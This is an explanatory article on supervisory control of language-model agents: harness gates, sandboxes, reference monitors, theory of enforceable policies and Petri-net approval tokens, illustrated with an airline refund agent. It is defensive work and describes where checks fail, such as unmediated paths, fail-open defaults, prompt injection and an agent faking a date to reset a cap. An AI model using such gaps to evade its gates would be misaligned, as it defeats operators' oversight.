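# Supervisory control of language-model components in agent systems

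## Language-model agents and the layers that check their actions

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads a context, proposes actions through tools, and reads the results before proposing more. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the context and carries out the tool calls. These agents edit code, manage databases and answer customers, and some of their actions have external effects, meaning changes outside the model's context such as a sent email, a deleted file or a payment. Supervisory control assigns decisions about these effects to a supervisor, which is any component outside the model with the authority to allow, block or change an action, pass it to a higher authority, or restart or stop the agent.

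### From text to effect

An airline's customer-service agent is a convenient example because researchers already test agents on one. The benchmark τ-bench includes simulated customers, a booking database and a written policy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the policy's cancellation rules. A customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Once the customer has flown any segment, the agent cannot help and must transfer the case.

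Suppose a traveller bought a $420 basic economy ticket three days ago, without insurance. The flight is running normally, and the traveller writes to ask for a refund. The policy does not allow one. Only two of the agent's tools can change anything, `cancel_reservation` and `pay_refund`.

The harness first assembles the context, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions, here containing the policy), the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, and the results of earlier calls. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The output may be a reply to the traveller or text in the agreed format for a tool call, such as `cancel_reservation("R7K2Q4")`. The call is only a proposal, and the booking stays unchanged until the harness executes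 it.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, set out the rest of the loop as an algorithm for the Agentao runtime. The harness parses the model's text into a record holding an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. If the call is malformed, the harness returns an error message to the model. Otherwise, a decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the state of the run and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. PROMPT refers the call to a person. DENY adds a message to the context telling the model that the harness refused the call. The harness then executes the remaining calls, cleans up their results and appends them to the context. The loop repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

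Only the execution step acts on the booking, so a bad proposal that the harness never runs wastes just a little of the airline's time. The results of execution become part of the model's next context. If an outsider wrote some of that text, such as a note on a booking or an email, it can influence what the model proposes next. When an outsider does this as an attack, security researchers call it prompt injection.

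### The stochastic component

A model given the same context twice may produce two different proposals. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software samples from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature governs how often it picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, yet outputs still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds its results, the order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A difference in the last digits can occasionally swap the two most likely tokens, and the rest of the text then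 develops differently.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much tool calls vary between runs. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each ran 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. When runs were compared two at a time, similarity in the sequence of tools averaged 0.87, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. The share of arguments that matched in both name and value averaged 0.69. Most of the argument differences looked harmless, such as another date format or search phrase, and argument consistency did not predict whether a task succeeded. These findings are less reassuring for `pay_refund`, because the amount is an argument and a different value would change the payment.

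Newer models have this problem too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task. The tasks included 26 from τ-bench's airline set whose answer keys had passed an earlier audit. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not have that setting. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency score on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. The average score over tasks was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run.

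Small changes in context also change what agents propose. When Rabanser and colleagues had a model paraphrase the instructions without changing their meaning, some agents behaved consistently, but many did not. The position of an instruction also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction to stop calling tools had no effect when the developers worded it politely and added it after an earlier, contrary command, but worked once they moved it to the top of its section and gave it explicit priority.

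Thinking Machines also shows how to rewrite the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the output. At temperature zero, the same context would then yield the same output every time. Predicting the model's proposals would still require a tractable description of the model that maps contexts to likely actions. Contexts are arbitrary text, no two long conversations are alike, and only the language model itself is known to compute the right probabilities. A thousand runs on the traveller's conversation give good frequencies for that conversation but are little help in predicting what the model will propose in the next one. *Reliability*, a page of AWS design guidance, warns that an agent that works perfectly in testing may behave unpredictably in production, for instance when its context window fills up.

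### Why a rule in the prompt is not a check

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the airline's policy, makes explicit that the agent receives the policy as its system prompt. The policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", and the booking system will cancel a reservation whether or not the 24 hours have passed. The rule therefore exists only as text in the model's context, alongside the traveller's pleading, and can only make a forbidden proposal less likely.

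How much less likely depends on the kind of rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models on user requests that conflicted with limits in the system prompt. On average, the models kept to limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time, limits on a tool's arguments or targets 91.5% of the time, and limits on whether a tool operation was permitted at all 71.0% of the time, the lowest of any category. The traveller's request conflicts with a limit of this last kind. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a conflict by design, so the 29% failure rate for these limits is not the rate to expect in ordinary traffic.

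Training helps reduce rule violations. In the airline tests of Rabanser and colleagues, the most recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all of them. A language model judged the violations, which adds some error. But even if bad proposals are rarer, training adds no separate check to stop one from changing a booking. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports findings that models violate explicit directives and follow instructions less reliably over many turns. Jin and colleagues do not treat natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

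In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic likewise says that the harness enforces permission rules, while prompt text shapes only what the model tries to do. The harness can also control which tools the model sees. According to the documentation, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule, such as one against file-deletion commands, leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls. An airline could similarly withhold `pay_refund` from an agent that only handles seat changes.

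### The layers and their powers

The usual arrangement has six layers, which the table lists in order from the text the model reads to the processes that keep the agent running.

| Layer | What it does | For the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks the model to follow rules | The cancellation policy in the system prompt |
| Sandbox and credentials | Limit which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach | No payment password inside the agent's process |
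| Gate | Decides on each proposal before execution | Compares the booking time with the clock |
| Runtime monitor | Observes the run, and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention | Flags ten refunds to one card in an hour |
| Human approval | Settles the cases that other layers pass up | A clerk signs off refunds above $500 |
| Supervision tree | Restarts or stops failing processes by fixed rules | Restarts an agent stuck on one lookup |

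A gate approves or rejects a proposed call before any sandbox applies, so a single call does not pass through the layers in the order listed above. The gate or the monitor may be fixed code or another model. According to *Tether* (2026), many production harnesses have a second language model review commands before they run.

Sandboxes and restricted credentials limit an agent regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes limits on files and network domains that the operating system enforces for each shell command and every process the command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that protects credentials. The agent's process holds only a narrow credential. The proxy verifies it, checks the content of the request (for example, that it pushes code only to the configured branch), and then attaches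 the real token. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. A sandbox controls the first, but rather coarsely. It can keep the airline's agent away from the payroll system, but it can't separate lawful refunds from unlawful ones, because both go to the same payment service.

A supervisor can have up to six powers over an agent. Four apply to a single proposed action: the supervisor can admit it, refuse it, substitute another action, or escalate the decision to a person. If the agent proposes a refund of $480 on a $420 ticket, for example, the supervisor can substitute the price the traveller paid or hand the decision to a clerk. The other two powers, restart and stop, apply to the agent as a whole, and neither recovers money that has already left the account. Few supervisors hold all six. The three outcomes in Agentao amount to admit, escalate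 and refuse, as do Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules, while a supervision tree can only restart and stop.

Refusal and substitution both leave the agent with a false belief about what happened unless the harness reports them. *Kairos* (2026), a design that holds effects back until a monitor has validated them, requires the monitor to inform the agent of each refusal so that the agent does not continue as if the effect had occurred. Without that notice, the airline's agent might tell the traveller that a refused refund is on its way.

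Multi-agent frameworks use "supervisor" in another sense. A "supervisor agent" is a model that splits up a task and delegates the parts to other models. It might send the traveller's seat question to one agent and the refund to another. This model is itself stochastic, and delegating a task does not authorise the actions needed to complete it. In Agentao, a parent agent can hand work to a sub-agent, but the sub-agent's tool calls still go through the permission check. A delegating model is a supervisor in the sense of supervisory control only if the harness also gives it authority over what the other models do.

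### The reference monitor

The standard for a gate comes from a problem the US Air Force had around 1970. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them would write programs to break the computer's protections. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism.

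- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the security it provides.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases.

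Anderson's example of failure was the commercial HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

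The requirement that the check always runs is now usually called complete mediation. It is one of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, according to Wikipedia's article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Agent systems can easily fail to meet it. A University of Vermont guide notes that Claude Code can reach the same file through its built-in file tools or a shell command, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The airline has the same problem if its agent can both call `cancel_reservation` and run database queries.

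*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires every path that can change cloud infrastructure to reject all credentials except the broker's own, so a call that skips the broker's check fails. Kairos instead places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, because a monitor at the tool-call layer would cover only the actions an agent declares. Shell commands are also hard to check because a command's text does not always show what it will do. Tether runs commands against a provisional copy of the file system and infers what they do from the system calls they make.

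To prevent tampering, *Agenra* (2026) has the application install rules that tool responses cannot rewrite, which matters for an agent that routinely reads text from strangers. Gates differ more in whether they meet Anderson's size condition. A rule comparing a booking time with a clock takes a few lines, and an engineer can test it exhaustively enough to trust it. A reviewer model has far too many parameters for anyone to analyse in Anderson's sense, however well it performs in practice. A system with verified code still depends on judgement. Agenra's core has machine-checked proofs, but at run time it checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

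Anderson's monitor also performed a simpler check than the airline's gate. It looked up whether a user may read a file. The airline's agent may cancel reservations, but not this one, and to determine that, the gate needs the fare, the booking time, the flight's status and whether anyone has flown a segment.

### Wrong verdicts and broken checks

A gate that meets all three conditions can still err, because its rule or its data may be wrong. A miss is a violating action that the check lets through. If the airline's gate tests the booking time but not whether the traveller has flown the first leg, it will pass some cancellations that the policy forbids. A false block is a permitted action that the check refuses. For example, if the airline cancels a flight but the status table lags by an hour, the gate can turn away a passenger who is owed a refund. The miss rate is a share of violating actions,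 while the false-block rate is a share of permitted ones. If 20 of 1,000 proposed cancellations break the policy, a gate that misses 10% of violations and blocks 3% of permitted actions will let 2 violations through and wrongly refuse about 29 customers. Tightening the rule usually reduces misses but increases false blocks.

A check can also fail to return a verdict, for example because the booking database is down or the reviewer model times out. The check is fail-open if the action then proceeds and fail-closed if the harness blocks it. Jin and colleagues choose fail-closed checks for malformed calls, unknown tools and cases where authority is ambiguous.

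Designers must separately choose what happens when the check works but no rule applies. In Agentao's published procedure, a well-formed call that matches no rule goes ahead unless the tool has been marked as needing confirmation. An airline's agent could therefore pay refunds without approval if nobody had written a rule for `pay_refund` or marked it as needing confirmation. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such a call would be blocked because access requires explicit permission.

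Failing closed also has a drawback. If a storm grounds the fleet and overloads the booking database, a fail-closed gate refuses every stranded passenger's request at once. An operator may sensibly fail closed on payments, which are hard to recover, and fail open on seat lookups.

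## Theory: which rules a gate can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some rules, even if it never fails and always has correct data. It can stop the airline's agent from refunding more than the ticket cost, but it cannot make the agent send a confirmation email, because it can only refuse actions the agent proposes. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out which rules a gate can enforce on ordinary programs, and recent work extends their results to agents whose tool calls take effect immediately.

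### Rules that break at a definite point

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that only watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would violate the policy. Schneider called this execution monitoring. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, whereas compilers and theorem provers analyse a program's code to learn what it could do in any run.

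An execution monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in the current run, and Schneider derived from this three restrictions on the rules it can enforce. First, whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. Second, if a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too, since the program might stop before later steps repair the damage. Third, every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never intervene.

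Policies that meet these restrictions are called safety properties. Each one requires that some specified bad thing never happens. "Never refund more than the fare" is a safety property because a run that breaks it does so at a particular refund, and nothing afterwards can change that. Whether a policy is a safety property doesn't depend on how much harm a violation does, so a rule that the agent must never write "Hello" is also one.

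A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Every customer eventually gets an answer". However long a customer has waited, an answer could still come, so there is no step at which the monitor could intervene. It also cannot enforce a rule that replies must reveal nothing about other customers' bookings, because whether a reply leaks information depends on what the agent would have written if those bookings had been different, and the monitor has access to only one run. According to Schneider, mechanisms that purport to prevent such leaks enforce some stricter safety property. One of his examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. Its monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and permits no sending in the second. The airline could impose the same rule on its agent, but the agent could then say nothing useful about a booking, because it has to read the booking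 first.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Any violation of "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time, which makes its passage an uncontrollable event. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

Schneider also showed that monitors running in tandem enforce all their policies together, so the airline can keep one gate for fares and another for revoked accounts. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one. Even a monitor that permits nothing prevents every forbidden action, so a theory of useful gates needs a second requirement.

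### Soundness, transparency and the power to delay

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, the technical report behind their 2005 journal article, supplied that requirement. They held a monitor to two standards:

- **Soundness:** everything the monitor lets out obeys the policy.
- **Transparency:** if a run already obeys the policy, the monitor preserves its meaning.

A sound gate misses no violations, and a transparent gate blocks nothing in a run that complies throughout. A gate that blocks everything is therefore sound but not transparent, while one that allows everything is transparent but usually unsound. Transparency is slightly weaker than having no false blocks, because it doesn't restrict what the gate does after the agent has proposed a violation.

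Ligatti and colleagues also defined a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. Schneider's monitors can only halt a run, but an edit automaton can also suppress actions or insert its own. In one example, a customer at a market takes apples and pays for them, in either order, and the policy requires both actions or neither. If the customer pays first, the automaton withholds the payment until the customer takes the right number of apples, then emits both actions together. If the customer never does, the payment never takes effect. A monitor that can only halt the run would have to either let the payment through, risking a payment without apples, or stop a run that might have complied.

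An edit automaton can apply this trick more generally by withholding all actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, and then releasing them. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs of finite length, this method can enforce any policy that a program can check on a single run, including policies that are not safety properties.

That result treats a delayed payment as equivalent to a prompt one. A stricter standard requires the monitor to forward each action of a compliant run before it sees the next. Under that standard, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even edit automata enforce only safety properties, despite their extra powers. Ligatti and colleagues considered this standard the right one for interactive programs that need an action's result before they can continue.

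A language-model agent is usually such a program. It reads the result of `pay_refund` before it decides what to tell the traveller. A monitor that holds the call back to see what the agent does next could wait forever, because the agent is waiting for the result. Some actions can be delayed, such as an email held in an outbox for a minute, and the Kairos design holds effects back for validation. But the harness must then tell the agent that the action is pending, and the agent must plan for the possibility that it never happens.

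### Gates for irreversible tool calls

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers the case where delay is impossible and effects are irreversible. Ray's gate has access to the history of effects and the proposed call, including data such as the recipient and the amount. It allows, blocks or replaces the call before it has any effect. The history does not include blocked calls. The gate can also check a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list, and the theorem assumes that the answers are always correct.

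Under these assumptions, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy if and only if the policy permits at least one run, the policy is a safety property, and the gate's memory is enough to tell permitted histories from forbidden ones. This memory consists of a finite set of states, registers that store values such as a user's name, and counters, which may include a separate counter for each recipient.

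If a policy meets both conditions, some automaton can read a history action by action and enter a "bad" state as soon as the history violates the policy. The gate runs this automaton alongside the agent. For each proposed call, it computes the next state, blocks the call if that state is bad, and otherwise allows the call and advances the automaton. The gate is sound because a run can violate a safety property only by entering a bad state, which the gate prevents. It is transparent because no action in a compliant run leads to a bad state, so the gate blocks none of them.

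For the other direction, suppose that a policy that is not a safety property has a sound and transparent gate. Some endless run must then violate the policy even though, after each step, some continuation would still comply. Let the agent propose this run one step at a time. The gate decides on each step using only the history and the proposed step, which together are also the beginning of a compliant run. Transparency therefore requires the gate to allow every step. The gate thus permits the whole violating run, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

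The memory condition follows because a sound and transparent gate is already the automaton that the first half of the argument needs. A finite history is permitted exactly when the gate, given its actions one at a time, allows all of them.

The published proof has a slip at this point. Ray defines soundness as the absence of finite violations. A policy such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" has no finite violations, so under this definition a gate that allows everything would enforce it, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if soundness requires the whole run to obey the policy, which is closer to how Ligatti and colleagues define it.

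Letting a gate make random choices or replace actions does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce. Ray extends the argument to gates that choose randomly, and a gate that can replace actions must still leave compliant runs unchanged. Replacing a refused action can, however, make the refusal less disruptive.

A gate's soundness holds for every possible stream of proposals. The theorem assumes nothing about how likely the model is to write any given tool call, or about whether an attacker has planted text in its context. An engineer can therefore guarantee that an agent never exceeds a spending cap, even if they can predict nothing else about it. The guarantee covers only effects, not the time a check takes or what the agent does after a refusal, such as retrying or giving up on the customer.

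### A transfer cap and a confirmation rule

One of Ray's running examples is a limit on how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate stores one running total for each recipient on each date. The table shows four proposals to the same recipient on the same day, with a limit of 500.

| Proposed transfer | Stored total | Total if allowed | Decision | New stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
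| 300 | 0 | 300 | Allow | 300 |
| 150 | 300 | 450 | Allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Refuse | 450 |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | Allow | 500 |

The refused transfer had no effect, so the total stays at 450 and the later transfer of 50 still fits. The gate enforces the rule as written, which may not cover everything its author wanted. If the agent had proposed the 100 before the 150, the gate would have allowed the 100 and refused the 150, regardless of which payment mattered more. An agent could also send 500 to each of twenty recipients, unless the gate keeps a separate total for all transfers. The date has to come from a clock that the operator trusts, because an agent that supplied it as an argument could get a new allowance by writing tomorrow's date.

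Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide what to do before it sees the next call. If it allows the payment, the money is gone, and the agent may go on looking up flights forever without confirming anything. If it refuses the payment or replaces it with another action, it may alter a run that would have complied. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both, as with the apples, but Ray's gate cannot hold a call.

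The rule's author could ask for something weaker. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, since a run breaks it at the moment of payment. "After a payment, the next action must be a confirmation" is also a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing every other action. But the agent can comply by doing nothing after the payment. Schneider found the same limit in electronic commerce, where a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but cannot make the seller deliver. If the airline's customers must receive confirmations, ordinary code in the payment service should send them.

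### Checking the rules before deployment

An engineer can also make a mistake that leaves a rule with no effect. Suppose the transfer rule refuses payments once a counter called `daily_total` passes 500, but the code that records payments adds them to `day_total`. Then `daily_total` stays at zero, so the gate never refuses anything. It would be useful to have a program that reads a set of rules and reports whether any sequence of actions could trigger a refusal.

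Ray proved that no program can do this for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof uses the Minsky machine, a minimal computer with two counters and a short program. Ray translates any such machine into a rule set in which each agent action executes one instruction and the rules forbid the action that would reach the halt instruction. The rule set can trigger a refusal only if the machine halts, and it has long been known that no program can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

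Enforcing these rules is still easy, because the gate only has to execute one instruction per action. But the engineer no longer has a general method for finding out in advance whether the rules do anything. A particular rule set may still be simple to analyse, and if every counter has a fixed ceiling, a program can in principle search the finite set of combinations of counter values. The theorem mainly gives designers of rule languages a reason to be careful about which kinds of counter they offer.

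Ray also describes a more restricted language in which the question is decidable. Its counters never decrease. Each test compares a fixed number with one counter, either as it stands or with the proposed amount added. Rules that apply to each recipient separately can read only that recipient's state. The question is then in PSPACE, meaning that a program can answer it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may grow exponentially.

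Two simplifications make this possible. First, a total that has passed 500 never comes back down, so the program can treat all higher values alike. For transfers in whole dollars, that leaves 502 cases: each value from 0 to 500, and "more than 500". Second, recipients do not affect one another's totals, so if the cap can ever trigger a refusal, it can do so in a run with only one recipient. The program therefore needs to examine only one recipient, even if the gate will serve a million.

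The restricted language still covers many common rules, including caps per recipient, rate limits, overall quotas, a login requirement before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. The language forbids resetting a counter to zero, but the gate can enforce a daily cap by starting a new counter for each date.

A cap on refunds net of repayments does not fit, because a repayment would lower the total. Recording refunds and repayments in two rising counters does not solve the problem, because the rule would have to compare the counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can make rising counters as powerful as counters that go down. The airline could cap gross refunds instead and accept some false blocks.

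Most of this theory is older than language-model agents, and Ray claims as new only the analysis of the restricted language and the way the paper combines existing results. The paper's proof was done by hand. An accompanying script compares the simplified counters with the full ones for caps of up to three and checks runs of up to five actions, which would catch some mistakes but can't replace a machine-checked proof.

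### Predicates that no program settles

All these guarantees depend on how the rules define their predicates. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message. This is the requirement of complete mediation again. Finding all the routes is laborious, but engineers can finish it if the sandbox limits what the agent can reach.

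The airline's cancellation policy is also manageable, because the facts it depends on are database fields that no one has to interpret.

Another of Ray's example rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. This is a safety property, and checking the list is a simple lookup, but the predicate "contains personal data" is hard to evaluate. A pattern can find most card numbers, but none will reliably catch "the passenger in 14C who missed Tuesday's flight because of her chemotherapy", which contains no name or account number but identifies one person to anybody with the seating plan.

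No known program decides such cases reliably, so the gate has to use a classifier or another language model. The theorem then applies to the classifier's version of the rule. When a recipient is not on the list, the gate will never release an email that the classifier flags, but it will release every email in which the classifier misses personal data. Ray analyses such gates with separate, statistical theorems about their rates of misses and false blocks.

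## Theory: supervising a component that cannot be modelled

Ray's gate blocks a call if the next state would break the rule. That is enough when only the agent's calls change the state, but a bank can also complete a payment, an airline can cancel a flight, or an engineer can declare an incident. A supervisor can observe these uncontrollable events but cannot block them. A call that is harmless when the gate admits it can still lead to harm because of a later event, so the gate has to account for the events that could follow before it admits a call.

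A supervisor can plan ahead without predicting what the model will propose, because control engineers, like Ray, require safety for every possible sequence of proposals. They model only the actions and events, and how each one changes the system's state. An engineer can usually do this even when they cannot predict what an agent will write next. For example, they can say what happens when a payment starts. They then look for a set of states that contains no forbidden state and that no uncontrollable event can leave. If the supervisor refuses every action that would leave the set, the system stays inside it whatever the model proposes.

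### Ancestors in control engineering

Ramadge and Wonham founded the theory of supervisory control for systems such as factories and communication networks, and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They divide a system's events into controllable and uncontrollable ones; a machine breakdown or a lost packet is uncontrollable. The supervisor chooses which controllable events to permit next based on the events it has observed so far.

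A supervisor can confine the system to a chosen set of event sequences only if the set is controllable, meaning that whenever a permitted sequence could continue with an uncontrollable event, the longer sequence is also permitted. If the set an engineer wants is not controllable, it has a unique largest controllable subset. Enforcing that subset interferes with the system as little as possible.

In their example, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's, which links rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to get back to their starting rooms. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they are still apart, but the cat could walk through the open door at any moment, so the supervisor must prevent this arrangement. The solution that Ramadge and Wonham computed shuts the mouse in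 its starting room once the cat has left its own, and vice versa. Computing it requires the layout of the maze but no model of where the cat prefers to go.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to software that learns by trial and error. A shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve at 94 litres does no immediate harm, but six more litres could arrive before the learner may close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

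The shield works for any learner because its calculation uses only bounds on how the tank behaves. If a faulty valve let in five litres a second, the tank's behaviour would fall outside those bounds and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture adds a trusted fallback. Sha explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small checker ensures that the fast program can only reorder the list, and tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system's output is therefore correct no matter what program or person does the fast sorting.

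For physical systems, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex then rejects a command only if it might make the system unstable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

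This approach requires a simple component that can take over. Few language-model agents have one, because no short verified program can finish an arbitrary coding task or settle a customer's complaint. When they need a fallback, they usually stop or hand the case to a person, which keeps the system safe but leaves the work undone.

A different approach treats the model's wrong outputs as disturbances. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in physical control systems, Du and Chan (2026) assume a bound on the probability that such a disturbance exceeds any given size. If the underlying controller tolerates small disturbances, the whole system should then remain roughly stable. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Error size is also easier to define for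 a speed setting than for a shell command.

### Approvals that an action uses up

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, bring supervisory control to agents that call tools. Their main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys the result. An attacker may have hidden an instruction to deploy immediately in the description of the bug. The gate executes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

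1. An interface can translate the model's text into one of the controllable actions that the gate knows about.
2. A validator accepts the content of the call, for example by comparing a recipient with an approved list.
3. The action's preconditions hold in the current state.
4. The supervisor permits the action in that state.

If any check fails, the model receives an error and may propose something else.

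The third check uses a Petri net, a type of model that tracks resources. Its places hold marks, and its transitions remove marks from some places and add marks to others. A transition can fire only if all the marks it needs are present. In Gu and Zhu's model, each transition is an action or an outside event. A mark can represent an approval, a unit of budget or a fact, for example that releases are not frozen. The state is the number of marks in each place.

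For each precondition, the designer chooses whether the action consumes the mark or only tests for it. Testing leaves the mark in place, so one approval can authorise any number of deployments, whereas a consumed mark can be used only once. The table shows the difference when a person approves one deployment and the agent proposes it twice.

| Event | If deployment spends the approval | If deployment only tests it |
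|---|---|---|
| A person approves | 1 mark | 1 mark |
| The agent proposes to deploy | Admit, 0 marks left | Admit, 1 mark left |
| The agent proposes to deploy again | Refuse | Admit, 1 mark left |

Every approval adds one mark and every deployment removes one. The number of marks cannot fall below zero, because a deployment cannot fire without a mark. For every possible sequence of events, therefore,

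unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals granted − deployments ≥ 0.

If there are no approvals at the start, deployments can never outnumber the approvals people have granted. Neither a prompt injection that rewords its request nor an agent that replays an old approval can change this. A mark can also carry data. If an approval carries a cryptographic hash of the software the reviewer saw, the agent cannot use it to deploy a different version. Similarly, an airline could require a clerk's approval to include the booking and the amount, and have `pay_refund` consume that approval.

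The number of unspent approvals can fall as well as rise, so this rule does not fit the restricted language in which Ray can check rules automatically. The inequality follows from the structure of the net and holds for any number of approvals. For the rest of their analysis, Gu and Zhu assume that the net has finitely many reachable states, which a program can search.

Gu and Zhu also simulated injected requests to deploy without approval. They used a script in place of a language model and ran 10,000 episodes at each of several attack rates, up to a 50% chance of injection at each proposal. Without the gate, about 15% of episodes had an unauthorised deployment even when there were no attacks, because the script sometimes proposed legitimate steps too early. A simulated classifier that missed 10% or 30% of injected requests reduced the harm from attacks but did not prevent these early deployments.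 The gate allowed no unauthorised deployments, but it refused about 1.5 legitimate but early proposals per episode. Its design rules out unauthorised deployments, since an unapproved deployment always lacks a mark. The simulation does not measure how often a real model would make such proposals or how it would react to a refusal.

### Working backwards from the forbidden states

Preconditions are not enough if an outside event can invalidate them after the action has started. In the release example, an incident can freeze all releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze. The deployment action tests that there is no freeze, but one may begin a moment later. The fourth check deals with this. An engineer computes in advance which states the supervisor must avoid:

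1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state in which an uncontrollable event could lead to a removed state. Repeat until there are none left.
3. Remove every state from which the agent can no longer reach an end state without passing through removed ones. End states include a completed task, a decision to stop and a handover to a person.
4. Go back to step 2, because step 3 may have removed a state that an uncontrollable event can reach. Stop when neither step removes anything.

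The supervisor then permits exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state. Without step 3, a supervisor could meet the safety requirement by refusing every action. If the starting state remains, the resulting supervisor is safe and a run can always finish. It also permits every action that any other supervisor with both properties permits. If the starting state does not remain, no supervisor has both properties.

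The diagram shows a simplified version of the last part of the release process. Single lines mark actions the supervisor can refuse, and double lines mark events it cannot prevent. An incident moves the system from the upper row to the lower one, and a thaw, which ends the freeze, moves it back.

```
approved --start--> rolling out ==finish==> LIVE
   ||                   ||
incident,           incident,
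  thaw                thaw
   ||                   ||
approved            rolling out ==finish==> FORBIDDEN
(frozen)            (frozen)
                        |
                        +-----abort-------> ABORTED
```

Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure completes it without further action by the agent, so the supervisor cannot refuse `finish`. The computation first removes the forbidden state. It then removes "rolling out (frozen)", because `finish` leads from there to the forbidden state. The agent could abort the rollout, but the rollout might finish first. The computation next removes "rolling out", since an incident could occur at any moment. The supervisor therefore has to refuse `start`, so the agent can never deploy anything.

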